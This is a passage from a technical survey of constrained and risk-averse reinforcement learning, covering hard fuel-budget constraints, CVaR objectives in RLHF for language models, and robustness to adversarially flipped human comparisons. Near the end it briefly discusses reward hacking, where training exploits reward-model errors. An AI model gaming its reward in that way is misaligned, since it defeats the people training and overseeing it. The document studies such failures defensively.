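Suppose a van driver has 10 litres of fuel and receives three job offers in turn. The first pays 30 and takes 6 litres, and the other two pay 24 and take 5 litres each. The best plan is to decline the first job and accept the others, for a total of 48. If the constraint applied only to expected fuel use, the driver could accept the first job and then one more with a probability of 80%. This policy would earn 49.2 and use 10 litres on average, but it would need 11 litres in 80% of runs.

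The example is a small knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to fit a limited space. McMahan and Zhu use this connection to prove that the general problem is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness. With two budgets, such as fuel and time, even finding a policy that always stays within both is NP-hard. Small changes in a budget can also have large effects. With 9.9 litres instead of 10, the van can earn only 30.

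These constraints are simpler than limits on expected cost in that some deterministic policy is always optimal, if it can take the cost so far into account. Every action that a permitted random policy might take must keep within the budget, so the agent can take the best one.

McMahan and Zhu's algorithm adds the cost so far to the state. Starting from zero cost, it lists the combinations of state and cost that the agent can reach using only actions that are certain to stay within the budget. Any ordinary planning or learning method then finds the optimal policy within this list. The list stays short if costs come in coarse units, but can grow exponentially if they have many digits. Rounding fine-grained costs lets the algorithm run in polynomial time, as long as single costs are not too large, but the agent may then slightly exceed the budget.

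*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) extends this approach to deterministic policies under expected-cost constraints and constraints that must hold with certainty. The algorithm gets as close to the optimum as desired, in time polynomial in the problem's size and in one over the permitted error. The earlier hardness result still applies, so no such algorithm can guarantee exact compliance with two or more budgets unless P = NP.

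*Saute RL* (2022) applies the idea to methods based on neural networks. It adds the remaining budget to the state and assigns an infinite penalty once the agent has used it up. This changes only the environment, so it works with any method that trains a critic. If training runs start with different budgets, the agent learns one policy for all of them. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts the starting budget as training proceeds, using either a standard feedback controller or Q-learning, and claims that this can reduce the number of violations during training.

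A constraint that must hold at every moment applies no matter how unlikely a violation is. If a fall would exceed the budget, the delivery robot is not allowed to enter the alley, whether the chance of falling is 5% or one in a billion. The robot also has to know that a fall is possible. McMahan and Zhu's list of safe actions depends on every cost an action might have, so a robot that has never seen the stairs would count the alley as safe.

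## Risk aversion in learning from human feedback

The methods so far assume that the agent receives a number for every reward and cost. Such numbers are hard to specify for a helpful answer or a considerate driving style. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare pairs of runs, and the agent infers a reward from their choices. Most methods assume that a person prefers run A to run B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the unknown reward. If A's reward were 2 points higher than B's, the person would prefer A 88% of the time.

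Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, describe how this works for a language model. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples, then fit a reward model to human comparisons, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the model's scores. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a run is a whole response, which usually gets its score only at the end. Training also penalises the model for drifting away from the reference model, which is the version before reinforcement learning. For a prompt x and a response y, the regularised reward is

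G = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

### What comparisons of whole runs reveal

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding the same constant to every run's reward doesn't change which run people prefer, and it shifts every policy's CVaR equally, so the constant doesn't matter when all runs start from the same state. But a language model answers many prompts, and people usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so the reward for each prompt is known only up to its own constant. If we pool the responses to all prompts and take the worst tenth, these arbitrary constants affect which responses are included. Computing CVaR separately for each prompt avoids this problem, as does using a classifier that scores every text on one scale.

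Comparisons of whole runs also don't reveal how the total reward splits into steps. Static risk can be computed from the total alone. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) proved in *RA-PbRL* that nested risk doesn't require the split either, if the agent remembers the whole history. A reward already earned is then a known constant, which passes through the risk measure unchanged, so the agent can count all the reward at the end.

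Even so, comparisons alone cannot rank policies by nested risk, which also depends on when the agent learns the results. In the earlier ten-step example, people who saw only the totals would rate all the timings the same, although the timings have different nested CVaRs. The agent has to learn this difference from the transitions it observes.

### Guarantees for small and structured problems

Chen, Du and colleagues (2023) gave the first guarantee of this kind, for nested CVaR, in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*. Their algorithm records one benchmark run and asks a person to compare every later run with it. Before each run, it picks the most favourable reward function and transition probabilities that still fit the data, then follows the best policy for them. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm instead chooses two promising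 policies each time and compares the runs they produce. In their setting, the reward need not be a sum over steps, but it must be linear in known features of the run.

Both results assume honest answers. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) allows an adversary to see each answer and flip up to C of them. The agent knows an upper bound on C but not which answers were flipped.

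In the table, K is the number of runs, H is their length, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D_P and D_R measure the complexity of the candidate transition models and reward functions. D and d are the numbers of features of a run and of a step, and m and κ are lower bounds on how steeply the choice probability rises with the reward difference. The table omits constants and logarithms.

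| Result | Objective | Reward | Regret after K runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Nested CVaR | Sum over steps | √(H³K/α^(H+1)) × (√(H D_P) + √(D_R/m)) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Static CVaR | Linear in features of the run | (S²A H^(3/2) + D) √K / α |
| Ni and Lai, known transitions | Static CVaR | Sum over steps, linear in features | (d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα) |

All three bounds grow like √K when the answers are honest, so the average shortfall per run goes to zero, but their constants differ greatly. For ten steps, the factor √(1/α^(H+1)) in the nested bound is about 45 at α = 0.5 and about 14 million at α = 0.05. Chen and colleagues also proved a lower bound for linear problems without human feedback. It has nearly the same exponential growth, so a better algorithm could not remove that growth in general.

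Zhao and colleagues also give a bound for nested risk, which contains a factor of one over the square root of the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits a state. If that probability is one in a million, the factor is 1,000. They constructed hard problems in which this factor is unavoidable, because nested risk can depend on a state that the agent almost never visits.

In Ni and Lai's bound, the effect of random noise in honest answers is multiplied by 1/√α and the effect of each false answer by 1/α. At α = 0.05, these factors are about 4.5 and 20. CVaR can multiply the weight of a single bad run by up to 1/α, but the average weight over all runs is still one. Random errors are spread over many runs, so the average weight limits their effect, whereas an adversary can concentrate false answers on the runs with the highest weight.

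Their algorithm limits the damage from false answers by giving less weight to the comparisons it is most uncertain about. It sets each weight before the answer arrives, so the adversary cannot influence it. Ignoring constants, false answers add more to the bound than the noise in honest answers once C exceeds √(αK). With α = 0.05 and a million comparisons, that is about 224 false answers, or 0.02%. If a fixed share of answers is false, C grows with K and the bound no longer guarantees that the agent approaches the best policy.

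Ni and Lai tested the method on a two-step problem with nine choices and four outcomes, at α = 0.2. With 20 of 6,000 comparisons flipped and known transitions, its total regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a version without the weights. When the agent also had to learn the transition probabilities, total regret was about 3,600 with the weights and 6,000 without them. A method that assumed honest answers sometimes had lower regret than both versions, but its confidence set, the range of plausible rewards, became unreliable. With 80 flips and known transitions, the set failed to contain the true reward in every trial.

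### Why these proofs do not cover language models

Zhao and colleagues and Ni and Lai assume a planner that finds the best policy exactly. Zhao and colleagues' small test problem, with four states, three actions and six steps, already has almost a million possible histories. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible 48-token responses. Chen and colleagues allow large state spaces, but their bound still grows exponentially with the length of the run, and their algorithm has to search all the plausible models.

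Another difference is that the theorems concern randomness in the environment, whereas the risk in a single response comes from the language model's own sampling. The next state is the current text plus the chosen token, so transitions are deterministic. A deterministic policy therefore gets a fixed score for each prompt, and both static and nested CVaR equal that score. In a conversation, the user's replies add randomness from the environment.

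*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies nested risk to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses nested rather than static risk because the best policy for static risk may depend on the history. This advantage seems small for language models, since the state already contains the whole text so far.

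### Bad prompts and bad responses

"The worst 1%" can mean several things for a language model. Suppose model A always responds harmfully to one prompt in 100 and never to the others, while model B responds harmfully to each prompt with probability 1%. A harmful response counts as 1 and any other as 0.

| Measure of harm | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% of all responses, pooled | 1 | 1 |
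| Worst 1% of responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average response to the worst 1% of prompts | 1 | 0.01 |

Chaudhary and colleagues trained on the worst responses in each batch, pooled over prompts. Their main test was the average score on the most negative or toxic prompts, so it would hardly register model B. Like Greenberg and colleagues, they lowered the risk level gradually. In one task, GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, had to continue a film review in a positive tone. In two others, it had to continue a text without toxicity. Higher scores are better throughout:

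| Score on the worst prompts | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The averages come from three training runs, and the film-review scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between runs. In a single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the film-review score rose from −1.51 to −1.11. The text became slightly less fluent by a standard measure. The risk-averse model also scored better over all prompts, which suggests that the extra practice on hard prompts made training more effective.

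### Constraining the whole distribution of harm

The earlier Safe RLHF method trains a second model to score harm and uses a multiplier to limit expected harm. Because the limit applies only to the average, very safe responses can offset a few terrible ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the distribution of harm, pooled over prompts and responses, with the reference model's, quantile by quantile. It requires the weighted sum of the improvements to reach a set amount. Putting all the weight on the worst quantiles gives a CVaR version of this constraint.

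The constraint adds up the weighted improvements across quantiles and ignores any deterioration. With equal weights and a required improvement of 10, suppose harm falls by 20 in the better 60% of quantiles and rises by 20 in the worse 40%. The improvements sum to 12, so the model passes, even though average harm has fallen by only 4 and the worst responses have become more harmful. The theorem guarantees the full reduction in risk only if no weighted quantile gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues say this deterioration typically disappears near convergence.

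They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, three times with each method. The trained harm model classified 55% of responses as safe before reinforcement learning, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% with the CVaR version. With equal weights, 92% were safe, which is no better than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had less harm in the tail than Safe RLHF, but its responses were more harmful on average and won fewer comparisons for helpfulness.

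A separate language model judged which response was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons, lost 24.9% and tied the rest. Both figures varied by about seven points between training runs, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. A version whose weights rise smoothly towards the worst quantiles did better, winning 30.4% and losing 20.7%.

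### One model for every risk level

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution after training. The objective is the CVaR of the regularised reward G, taken separately for each prompt. A second network takes the prompt and α and predicts the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

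They trained Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, at five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at values in between. These are the results on a task that scores harmlessness:

| Model | CVaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Earlier method, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Earlier method, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Earlier method, trained at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
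| One model for every α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single model performed almost as well as separate models trained for each level, with about 1% more parameters. Liu and colleagues report comparable results for models of up to 8 billion parameters. But the model trained at α = 0.1 also did well at both levels, and at α = 0.8 it beat the model trained at α = 0.9, so there was little reason to choose a higher α on this task.

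If there is no limit on what the network can represent, the best policy for ordinary RLHF also maximizes the CVaR of G at every α. This policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Substituting that probability into G cancels the reward, so every response to a prompt has the same G, and the CVaR of G equals its mean. No other policy can have a higher CVaR, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and no policy has a higher mean.

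For example, suppose the reference model gives a good response that scores 2 and a bad one that scores 0 equally often, and β = 1. The best policy still gives the bad response 12% of the time. G is 1.43 for both responses, because the penalty becomes a bonus for a response that is rarer than under the reference model. If the objective were instead the CVaR of the plain score at α = 0.1 minus the average penalty, the best policy would give the bad response about twice in a billion attempts. Gradient ascent from the reference model would not find that policy, because the worst tenth of responses are all bad until the probability of a bad response drops below 10%.

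In Liu and colleagues' method, α can thus matter only because networks and training are limited. Their convergence theorem guarantees convergence to a stationary point, which may be poor. A second theorem bounds the loss at risk levels not used in training, but assumes the model is already close to optimal at the levels that were.

### When the learned reward is wrong

A risk measure over responses takes their scores as given. Suppose a reward model assigns a score of 5 to confident but dangerous medical advice whose true value is −10. A language model that always gives this advice has a CVaR of 5 at every α, so stronger risk aversion provides no protection.

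Risk aversion can increase the effect of errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model misjudges a kind of response by 1 point, and 2% of responses are of this kind. The mean is then off by 0.02, but if all these responses are in the worst 5%, CVaR at α = 0.05 is off by 0.4.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models are imperfect proxies and that training can exploit the errors (reward hacking), so they also had a separate language model judge safety. On the harmlessness task, it rated models trained for a single risk level safer than theirs in 52% to 56% of comparisons, which roughly agrees with the scores. This check is useful, but a judge can make the same mistakes as the reward model. Chittepu and colleagues measured the 97% they report with the same harm model they used in training.

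Guarding against a wrong reward requires a risk measure over possible reward functions, just as an agent with an unknown model can guard against wrong transition probabilities. Suppose three reward models all fit the comparisons, and they give one response scores of 6, 6 and −2 but give another response 3 each time. The first response has the higher average, but an agent that maximises the worst score picks the second. Ni and Lai cite a 2025 method that applies CVaR to uncertainty about the reward in this way, using comparisons collected in advance. The method can help only if at least one of the plausible reward functions gives the dangerous response a low score.
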